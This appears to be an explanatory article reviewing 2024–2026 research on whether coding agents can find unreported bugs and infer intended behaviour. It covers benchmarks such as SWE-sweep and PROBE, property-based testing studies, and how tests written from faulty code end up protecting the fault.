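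Yu and colleagues call the rejected fixes incorrect, but one of their main examples is less clear-cut. The task was to change how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL, a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the maintainers' fix first converts the password to text. Twenty-five submitted fixes left out the conversion and would fail if the password were stored as a number. The original tests used only a text password, and the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric ones. The evidence that numeric passwords should work is the maintainers' fix, which the agents couldn't see. A careful programmer might still have added the conversion, since it takes almost no effort.

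Good fixes can also fail the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests that an incomplete fix can pass, which human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Others have tests that require details missing from the task description. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, the best models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so a high score partly reflects faults in the tests.

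Maintainers can judge things that the tests don't cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

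The figure of one half is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR gave them human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%.

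## Can an agent find bugs that nobody has reported?

An agent that audits the billing system without a customer complaint to guide it has to work out for itself what the system should do, then notice that it does something else. A job that counts from the wrong date, for example, raises no error and produces a bill that looks normal.

### Faults that are wrong under any intent

Some behavior is a bug whatever the program's owners intended, such as hanging forever, deleting data by accident or reading memory outside the program's own tables. An agent can often confirm such a bug by running the program.

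Agents have become very good at finding some unreported bugs. In 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 of them in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla maintains the browser, so its fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. Browser vulnerabilities are often memory errors.

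Even in security work, an agent sometimes has to know what people intended. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reports that false alarms come most often from a model misjudging which inputs a system can trust. For example, a model might report that an attacker could change a settings file that only the company's administrators can edit. One team found that the model did best on systems whose documents described the design and the likely attackers. Where that description was clear, 90% of its findings were exploitable.

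Few ordinary bugs can be identified only by behaviour that would be wrong whatever the developers intended. Only two of the 4,025 bugs in SWE-sweep that Lieret and colleagues could classify were of this kind. The version-control library go-git could crash when two searches ran at the same time, and the image-processing library OpenCV could read past the end of a colour table. Many of the other bugs also caused crashes or hangs, but the repository contained other evidence that the behaviour was wrong.

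### Bugs that the repository gives away

SWE-sweep, published on 30 November 2026, contains 4,068 bugs from 100 open-source repositories in 22 programming languages. Lieret and colleagues collected past fixes that came with a user's report and tests, and estimated when each bug first appeared. For each project, they chose a moment in its history when many of these bugs existed at once. The agent gets the project as it was at that moment and has to find and fix as many bugs as it can, without bug reports, change history or internet access.

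Each bug has hidden tests from the maintainers' fix. An agent gets credit for a bug if all its hidden tests pass and the project's existing tests still pass. The median fix changes seven lines. Those lines had typically gone unchanged for 481 days, and the maintainers didn't fix them for another 293 days.

A test like this would be unfair if an agent could not tell a bug from a deliberate choice. Lieret and colleagues therefore kept a bug only if it was wrong under any intent or if the repository itself showed what the software should do. Four of the bugs they accepted show how different that evidence can be:

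- In SciPy, a library for scientific computing, a function checked its first input for missing values twice and never checked its second. An existing test already expected the correct result.
- NumPy, a library for numerical work, documents the formula for its variance function. For some complex numbers, the code computed something else.
- Jest, a testing tool, can save a set of data and load it again. One wrong index meant that the loaded data differed from the original.
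- In click, a library for command-line programs, a variable called `last_option` could end up holding an earlier option.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged each candidate bug after reading the user's report, the fix and the tests. A bug entered the benchmark only if all three accepted it, which excluded 40% of about 9,000 candidates.

The 40% rejection rate is only a rough guide to the share of bugs for which the repository doesn't show the intended behaviour. Most of the rejected candidates were new features labelled as fixes, such as support for one more type of web request in the Java framework Quarkus. Nobody could have discovered these as bugs because supporting them was never part of what the software was supposed to do. A few others only sped up a correct result. The figure is also inflated because keeping a candidate required all three models to accept it. All three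 rejected only about 19% of the candidates, and at least one model would have kept each of the other rejected ones.

The gson case is closer to a real gap in intent. Someone wanted gson, a library for reading data files, to turn a piece of text into a number, but the repository contains no record of that requirement. The late fee on day 30 would fail the filter for the same reason if the contract were kept outside the repository.

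The figure could also be too low for a system like the billing program. Lieret and colleagues chose these 100 projects partly because they have public bug reports and good tests. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the repository and each bug's hidden tests, and asked it to find evidence for the behaviour the tests require. It found several kinds of evidence for most bugs.

| Evidence of the expected behaviour | Share of bugs |
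|---|---|
| An existing test | 88.1% |
| A rule that the code follows elsewhere or must follow to be consistent | 82.4% |
| A docstring | 57.9% |
| Documentation | 47.7% |
| Similar code that behaves differently | 39.3% |
| Names and assertions | 28.4% |
| A standard that the project refers to | 11.1% |
| A mathematical or scientific definition | 9.5% |
| Callers or examples | 8.3% |
| Declared types | 7.7% |

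An undocumented system would lack docstrings and other documentation, and perhaps most of the tests, but it would still have internal rules and pieces of code that resemble each other.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a great advantage because it could see from the hidden tests which behaviour to look for. Finding support for a known answer is much easier than noticing that something is wrong. Four of the researchers reviewed 50 of the accepted bugs and agreed that the bugs were discoverable, but they too could see the report and the fix.

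### How many the agents fixed

The agents fixed very few of the bugs. The table gives each model's best result, in the mini-SWE-agent harness.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Average cost per repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7% | $72.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | $2.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.5% | $3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3% | $53.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.6% | $24.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | $1.22 |
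| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.1% | $0.06 |

None of the seven is a GPT-6 model, so the best agents of late 2026 might do better. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in large repositories, fixing 1.2% of the bugs in those with more than 500,000 lines of code, compared with 13.4% in those with fewer than 100,000.

No run reached its limit of 1,000 steps or 12 hours. The longest stopped after 648 steps, and the slowest took 5.5 hours. Depending on the model, the median run read between 2.6% and 6.9% of a repository's files. GPT-5.6 Luna raised its score on the five repositories with the most bugs from 1.6% to 3.5% over ten attempts, each continuing from the last.

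To find out what made the task hard, Lieret and colleagues gave agents extra information about the 684 bugs in 20 of the repositories.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
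| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Users' bug reports helped the agent much more than the locations of the bugs did. The cleanest comparison is between the two settings with a separate run for each bug, since they differ only in whether the agent sees the report. In both, GPT-5.6 Sol was told which lines contained a bug and had only that bug to fix. It fixed 39.2% of the bugs without the report and 87.3% with it.

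The 48-point difference reflects more than missing intent. A report often includes an input that triggers the fault, which the agent can run to check its fix. All the bugs had also passed the filter, so the repository always contained evidence of the right behaviour. A report saves the agent from having to find and interpret that evidence. It would matter even more in a system without such evidence.

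SWE-sweep can't give credit for fixing bugs that nobody has reported, so some of an agent's uncredited changes may have fixed real bugs. Models counted between 3,843 and 4,427 distinct fixes in GPT-5.6 Sol's work, about as many as there are bugs in the benchmark, but only about 190 of the benchmark's bugs ended up fixed. Claude Opus 5 attempted fewer than 400 fixes and got credit for about 50, so its attempts were about three times as likely to count.

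### Real bugs that maintainers don't fix

Paina, Müller and colleagues (October 2026) built the benchmark *PROBE* from 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They went through the maintainers' next 18 months of changes and found fixes for 2,457 bugs that already existed on that date. An agent is given the old version and only has to report bugs, not fix them.

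Another model judged whether each report matched a known bug, based on whether fixing one would also fix the other. On pairs labelled by experts, 99% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 98% of the true matches. The agent's recall is the share of known bugs it found, and its precision is the share of its reports that match a known bug.

When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole repository, it reported a handful of bugs and stopped. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 65 reports in total across the 20 projects and found 0.9% of the known bugs. The researchers then divided the projects' files into 740 groups and gave each group its own session, with a description of the project and the code that calls those files or is called by them. Recall rose to 7.6%. The other results below also use this method.

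| Model and reasoning effort | Recall | Precision | Reports | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | Not measured |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | Not measured |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | 6,675 | 95% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8,372 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 11.0% | 6.9% | 4,204 | 95% |
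| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | 64% |

On the full set of projects, every agent found less than 21% of the known bugs and had a precision below 9%. Stronger models and more reasoning raised recall, mostly by producing more reports, but precision hardly changed. To save money, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on only five of the projects. Its recall there was 21.2%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.9% at medium effort on the same five.

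These figures are higher than SWE-sweep's partly because the task is easier. The projects have at most 200,000 lines, someone has already divided up the work, and a report counts without a working fix. PROBE is harder in one respect, since it doesn't limit its bugs to those an agent could discover from the repository. A researcher who checked 100 entries in the list of known bugs found that 12 were invalid.

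#### Why precision can't be high

PROBE counts an agent's report of a real bug as a miss if the maintainers hadn't fixed the bug by July 2026. To estimate how much this matters, Paina and colleagues measured how quickly fixes for the old bugs were declining, fitted three curves to the trend and extended them. The curves imply that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the old bugs within five to ten years. If an ideal agent reported exactly those bugs, between 26% (2,457 ÷ 9,400) and 47% (2,457 ÷ 5,200) of its reports would match the 2,457 known bugs.

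The choice of ten years matters because the curves predict very different eventual totals, from 13,000 fixes in one to about 748,000 in another. Paina and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that people find the more relevant bugs earlier. Even the lowest ceiling, 26%, is three times the best precision any agent reached across the 20 projects, so the short window explains only part of the gap.

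Most of the reports still appeared to describe real bugs. A panel of models examined 100 reports from each of nine agents and had to demonstrate each bug by running the code on a realistic input. The panel confirmed 85% of the reports it could decide on.

That figure is probably somewhat too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 35 of the 43 uncertain ones. The panel and the researcher reached opposite verdicts on nine reports, all of which the panel had accepted and the researcher rejected. The researcher confirmed 75% of the reports they reached a verdict on, or 57% of all 180. Each demonstration also needed a judgment that the behaviour it showed was wrong, and a language model made most of those judgments.

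#### What agents over-report and what they miss

Agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs. Paina and colleagues sorted both sets of bugs into 33 types. The table shows some of the largest differences, averaged over 14 combinations of model and effort.

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled extreme value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
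| Faulty pattern for matching text | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for a kind of input that the software supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Advertised feature that doesn't work | 4.7% | 2.6% |

An agent can often spot the first three types by reading a few lines closely. Most of the types it misses are omissions, which it can notice only if it knows what the software is supposed to cover. In the billing system, an agent would probably report that customers in credit get a negative fee. It would be less likely to report that the monthly job ignores payments by cheque, because nothing in the job mentions cheques.

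Maintainers also learn of bugs by using the software or hearing from its users. Of their fixes, 10.8% concerned bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of an operating system, compared with 4.7% of agents' reports. Another 3.8% needed a person to look at the screen or a finished document, compared with 0.7% of agents' reports.

For a typical type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as one run did with the maintainers' fixes. A second agent is therefore a weak check on whether the first has found bugs that people would care about.

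Paina and colleagues see the different mix as a sign of the maintainers' priorities. They argue that if maintainers had merely run out of time, the unfixed bugs would be the same types as the fixed ones. This is a fair argument that lack of time isn't the only cause, but maintainers also can't fix bugs they have never heard of, and users mostly report the ones they run into. Some of the agents' unmatched reports could describe bugs that the maintainers would gladly fix if they knew about them.

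### Testing a rule instead of an example

In the experiments above, the agents mainly read code. Another approach is to have the agent write down a rule that the software should obey and let a machine search for exceptions. A *property-based test* does this. In Python, programmers usually write such tests with a library called Hypothesis, as in this one for the late fee:

```python
@given(balance=st.integers(), days_late=st.integers(0, 365))
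def test_fee_is_never_negative(balance, days_late):
    assert late_fee(balance, days_late) >= 0
```

Hypothesis calls `late_fee` with many balances and dates until the rule fails, then looks for the simplest failing input. Here that would be a balance of −1 on day 31, which gives a fee of −0.015. But if the company deliberately pays customers 1.5% when it holds their money for more than 30 days, the test is wrong.

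Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write and run such tests in Claude Code. Their instructions, published in October 2025, have six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose rules that the code claims to follow, based on its descriptions, its comments or the way other code uses it.
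4. Write a Hypothesis test for each rule, using only inputs that the code is meant to handle.
5. Run the tests. If one fails, check that the failure is repeatable, that the input is realistic and that the code really makes the claim, and revise the test if it was a false alarm. If one passes, check that it tests something.
6. Report any remaining bug, with the failing input, a short script to reproduce it and, if possible, a fix.

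The second half of step 5 matters. In one run, the agent had written a test that could not fail because it caught and discarded every error. The agent noticed this when reviewing the test, removed that code, and found a bug.

The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They picked 30 well-known packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56.

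Claude Opus 4.1 then scored all 984 reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of the 50 to be valid bugs, and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports in the top 80% could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The share among all 984 is probably lower, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

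The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports (Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both had the code, the failing input and the agent's explanation, so they probably disagreed less about what the programs did than about whether that behavior was wrong or worth a maintainer's time. Ranking the reports by their score on a second, stricter scale helped identify the good ones. Of the 21 with the highest score, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

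#### Bugs that the maintainers accepted

Maaz and colleagues sent five of the most interesting bugs to the packages' maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One of the three was in `numpy.random.wald`, a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent wrote a test for this and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers when the distribution's mean was 100 million or more.

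The agent suggested replacing any negative number with zero or drawing again, which would have hidden the symptom. In a follow-up article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues call that fix incorrect. They traced the fault to a calculation that lost nearly all its accuracy by subtracting two almost equal numbers. Their replacement, which NumPy accepted, has a relative error nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller.

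In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, a function that should split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into pieces returned the first piece over and over. The agent found this by checking that the pieces combine to give the original. In the third case, a text-processing library wrote colour codes without their closing bracket. The rules these bugs break come from mathematics, the meaning of splitting and a published format, so almost any owner would agree with them.

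The agent did worse where the rule was a design choice. The maintainers of the date library python-dateutil said the behaviour in the fifth report was intended, and a report about the web library Requests was a similar false alarm.

Checking the reports was the expensive part. In a second phase, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times on ten important packages and paid three experts to review the most serious findings, which took about an hour per bug. The researchers dropped any finding that at least one expert doubted.

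#### Newer models and written rules

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to Claude Opus 5 for ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They ran the finished tests for half an hour per program and examined 30 of the distinct failures, of which nine were real bugs. This 30% isn't comparable with the 56% above, because the 56% came from reports that the agent had already vetted and excludes the worst-scoring fifth.

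The maintainers' answers are stronger evidence. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports, of which 44 described bugs that other people had already reported after the model's training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, fixed 23 and rejected three, and have not yet answered the others. They agreed with nearly every report they answered, although the researchers chose which ones to file.

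The agent took the rules behind 78% of the tests from documentation. For example, the manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, explains that `*/2` in the field for the day of the week means every second day from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual and compared it with the times that cronie's own tool listed, which included midnight on a Monday. Without the manual, the agent would have had no reason to think a Monday job was wrong.

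Agents can find most violations of documented rules. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, each of which breaks a rule in the library's documentation. When told to use the testing library Hypothesis and cover all the documentation, the best model exposed 83% of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.8 exposed 81%. When asked more vaguely to find a bug, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after the first one.

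Planted bugs make the method look better than it is, since Jing and colleagues kept only those that a property-based test could catch. Paina and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' method with GPT-5.6 Luna on PROBE's Python projects, and it found 0.9% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. It made only 97 reports at medium effort, but 15.5% of them matched a known bug, more than twice the precision of the long audits.

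An agent can also get a rule without documentation by comparing two things that should agree. *Ephyra* (2026) describes a testing system from November and interactive sessions in which people and coding agents found 167 confirmed bugs in six open-source systems, 151 of them in the databases SQLite, Turso and PostgreSQL. Their checks included comparing a program with another implementation or a simpler model of it, and comparing the answers to related queries.

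In the billing system, an agent could compare the monthly job with the corporate fee code in `legacy` in this way. If one counted from the statement date and the other from the due date, the agent would have found a discrepancy that no customer had reported. The billing manager would still have to say which date the company meant to use, or whether it meant to treat corporate customers differently.

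## Why do agents take a program's mistakes for its intended behaviour?

Comparing the monthly job with the corporate code exposes a mistake only if the two disagree. Suppose the owner wanted the fee to start on day 30, but both pieces of code start it on day 31. An agent that has only the code will probably record "no fee on day 30" as a rule, because a mistake that a program makes every time looks just like a rule.

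### Three tests of the late fee

An agent could write any of these tests for `late_fee`:

```python
def test_from_the_code():
    assert late_fee(200, 30) == 0

def test_from_the_owner():
    assert late_fee(200, 30) == 3.00

@given(balance=st.integers(0, 1_000_000), days_late=st.integers(0, 365))
def test_fee_never_falls(balance, days_late):
    assert late_fee(balance, days_late + 1) >= late_fee(balance, days_late)
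```

For the first test, the agent read or ran the function and copied its result. For the second, it used the owner's rule to calculate 1.5% of 200. The third is a property-based test that checks that the fee never falls as lateness increases. It leaves out customers in credit, whose fee drops from 0 to −3.00 on day 31.

| Test | Current code ("more than 30") | Corrected code ("30 or more") |
|---|---|---|
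| From the code | Passes | Fails |
| From the owner's rule | Fails | Passes |
| Fee never falls | Passes | Passes |

Only the second test exposes the bug. The third passes on both versions and would also pass if the fee started on day 10 or day 300. The first does the most harm because it makes the free day 30 look deliberate. When someone corrects the function, that test fails, so the correction looks like a mistake.

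The same thing happens when an agent checks one part of a program against another part that shares the error. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, warns that code that writes and reads its own data stays consistent even when it is wrong. If the billing system saved every date a day late and subtracted a day when loading it, a test that saved and reloaded a date would pass. *TinyMonOS* recommends checking against something the agent did not write, such as the Linux kernel in its own case.

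### Judging an answer by the code

Researchers measured this tendency in language models before coding agents were common. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models a Java method and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. In some cases they had put a small fault into the method. The fault should not have affected the models' answers, since an assertion is correct if it matches what the method is supposed to do.

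When shown the whole class, all four models accepted fewer of the correct assertions if the code was faulty. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47%, DeepSeek V3's from 55% to 39%, and the other two models' by 7 and 9 percentage points. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 also rejected more of the wrong assertions when the code was faulty, so they were not simply agreeing with the code. The faults may have made them more likely to reject any assertion.

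The models inferred the intended behaviour partly from names. When the researchers changed the names in developers' tests to ones like `test0` and `var1`, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

Models of that generation did better when they were given an input that triggers the bug. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave GPT-4o mini and StarCoder such an input for each of 36 real Java bugs, without mentioning that there was a bug. When the models also saw the faulty class, they wrote assertions that failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one in 53.6% of attempts.

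One of the bugs was in jsoup, a library for processing web pages. A copied list of permitted page elements changed whenever the original did. But the comment above the faulty code describes the copy as a "deep copy", meaning an independent one, so a model could learn the intended behaviour from the class itself. `late_fee` has no comment about when the fee should start, and the agent would also have to think of trying day 30.

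### Tests that inherit a fault

When one model writes both the code and its tests, it can repeat its own error. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis studied this in *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), using GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of short Python exercises. The researchers kept at most one faulty solution per exercise, choosing one that ran without crashing and failed as few of the benchmark's tests as possible, and then asked for tests.

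Tests written from the exercise's description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model wrote the tests in the same conversation, right after the faulty code. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one.

Compared with having only the description, the models caught 15.1 percentage points fewer faults on average when they had only the code, and 13.2 points fewer when they had both, so adding the description to the code barely helped. Once the models could see an implementation, they seem to have based their tests mostly on it.

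The problem seems to be wrong expectations rather than a lack of thorough testing. Nearly every set of tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines. In many cases, tests written from the description ran into the faulty behaviour less often than the other tests but caught it more often. The other tests must frequently have reached the fault and accepted the faulty answer. For the same reason, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that running more of a buggy program's lines does not necessarily mean the tests will find the bug.

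Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests, or to review their tests afterwards, didn't fix this. Their fault detection rate was still 13.4 points lower than when they worked from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it reviewed its work and 4,374 from the description, but the smaller set caught more faults.

Asking for a summary of the code first didn't help either. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives a more promising example, in which a model wrote a docstring from buggy code and the docstring led to a test that caught the bug. A summary probably helps when the model describes what the function's name implies, but not when it describes what the lines do. Either way, a summary of `late_fee` would say that the fee applies after 30 days, since neither the name nor the code suggests otherwise.

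Even the best result, 25%, is low, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to catch. A model that misread a description when writing the code could also misread it when writing the tests. On one of the three sets of exercises, the researchers tried deliberately vague descriptions. Tests written from these still caught 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more of the faults than tests written with both the code and the description in view. So one imprecise sentence from the billing manager could help a tester more than all the code in `late_fee`.

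### Regression tests that protect a fault

A regression test records how a program behaves so that a later change can't break it unnoticed. Agents can write many of these tests from the code, which may seem like an easy way to make undocumented software safer to change.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, tested in October what happens when the code is already wrong. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes) that maintainers had accepted from SciPy, the data-analysis library pandas and the quantum-computing toolkit Qiskit. They planted small faults in the changed functions, such as a different comparison or constant. An example would be changing "30 or more" to "more than 30" in `late_fee`. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could write a test to catch.

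Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the difference between them. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on the faulty version and on the original, correct one.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
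| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required the faulty behaviour were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in the ordinary way raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. The test passed and ran the right lines, which was all the model had to achieve, though a person would probably wonder why the default use of a function always fails.

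Charoosaei and colleagues give two causes. First, a model that sees only the faulty code may take its behaviour as intended. Second, the procedure copies existing tools, which accept a test only if it passes on the current code, so they repair or discard any test that would have exposed the fault. The 2.4% to 4.8% of tests that revealed a fault still failed after six turns. The researchers kept these tests, but an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed, and the researchers suggest trying a procedure that doesn't require tests to pass.

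They also followed 2,480 of the fault-defending tests through up to 49 later pull requests, typically over four to nine months. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still accepted their fault, and nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The persistence is unsurprising, since a test keeps passing as long as the behaviour it describes stays the same. It matters more that the projects' own later tests missed most of the faults, catching 36% of them in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

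The faults were artificial and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so the percentages may differ for real bugs and stronger agents. But the second cause doesn't depend on the model, because a stronger model with the same instructions would also have to make its test pass on the faulty code.

Tests written from an undocumented system's code are still useful as a record of what the system actually does, especially before a rewrite. The danger is that people forget the expected values came from the code. From a name like `test_day_30_is_currently_free`, the next programmer could at least tell that nobody had checked the rule with the owner.

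### Giving the tester the rules

The remedy is therefore to take the expected answer from somewhere other than the code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured in July how much this helps. In their main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules. One request was for a function that limits a number to a range, but it didn't say what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one. The full specification requires an error in that case, but a typical draft returned a number.

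Thirty of the 48 drafts broke at least one rule. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing any of the code, and the researchers varied what else it received.

| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with instructions to list the behaviours to test first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The request, with instructions to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 of 30 |
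| The request, checked with properties on random inputs | 28 of 30 |
| The request and the specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and the specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

The information in the specification accounted for most of the difference, since a plain paragraph worked nearly as well as a list. Property-based testing did nearly as well without the specification, but in 2 of 15 sets of properties the tester invented a rule that the Roman numeral IIII must be rejected, which the correct program broke. The tester that only had instructions to try extreme inputs also made up answers. On three harder functions, it failed correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for the tester that had the rules.

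These results partly follow from the study's design. The programs broke rules that the researchers had withheld from the models that wrote them, so a tester that knew the rules was bound to do better. On eight tasks where the difficulty was in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes, so basing the tests on a specification made no difference. The advantage held on six tasks whose hidden rules came from published standards, where the tester with the rules caught every fault and the one told to try extreme inputs caught 32%. The late fee resembles these cases, since the owner knows something that the programmer apparently didn't.

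An agent that knows the rule can still miss a mistake if it tests an input that doesn't expose it. In a further set of tasks, one rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which the program rejected, and missed that it accepted −1. Similarly, an agent that knew the owner's rule, "from the thirtieth day", could test it on day 45 and get 3.00 from both versions of the function.

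The specification also has to be right. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty drafts. When they added a wrong rule that described the bug as correct, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests now asserted something false. But the correct rule was still in the list, whereas a specification that an agent extracted from `late_fee` would contain the wrong rule and nothing to contradict it. They didn't test that case.

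A specification helps much less with harder faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026) kept only the most challenging faults in AI-written code. The corrected tests detected at most about 30% of these faults, even with inputs that trigger them and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

### Starting from the requirements or from the code

The experiments so far used single functions or small changes, but in November *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whole applications. Coding agents had built 25 of them from written requirements, including a photo-sharing site, a chat program and a shop. Two versions of a testing agent, both running Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, then looked for bugs with property-based tests.

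One version received the requirements and the code. It had to write down rules from the requirements before opening any source file. It could then read the code to find promising inputs and could add new rules, but it was told to "never treat [the code] as the oracle". The other version received only the code and used the method from Maaz and colleagues' *Agentic Property-Based Testing*.

A third agent, also Claude Opus 5, received both agents' failing tests without knowing which method had produced each one. It grouped them into 169 distinct candidate bugs. Both methods found 70 of these, the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and the agent that had only the code found another 43. The table sorts the candidates that only one method found.

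| Type of bug | Only from the requirements | Only from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled input | 9 | 21 |
| Wrong rule or calculation | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong status, or outdated or lost data | 19 | 5 |
| Actions that overlap or stop halfway | 7 | 4 |
| Access, identity and unsafe content | 6 | 5 |

When the agent started from the code, it tended to miss bugs in how a user moves through the product. For example, the requirements for the photo-sharing site say that following a public account takes effect immediately. But if someone asked to follow a private account that later became public, the request stayed pending forever. The code was internally consistent, since it returned the status of any existing request.

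When the agent started from the requirements, it tended to miss bad inputs that no product document mentions. In the shop, a malformed quantity crashed the cart. The agent that had only the code noticed that some pages checked their numbers, inferred that all of them should, and found the ones that did not.

Missing documentation inside the code also limited the code-only agent. In an application for storing source code, two people saving changes at the same moment could both get a confirmation even though one change was lost. The agent wrote tests for simultaneous actions, but it based them on guarantees documented in the code. The function that saved changes had no docstring and no protection against simultaneous saves, so the agent found no guarantee to test.

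#### Fixing the wrong side

Both agents found the most instructive bug, which was in the chat program. Members with a certain permission can remove other members who don't outrank them. The program applied this rule in two places, once to decide whether to show the "remove" button and once to carry out the removal. When two members had equal rank, the program hid the button but still allowed the removal.

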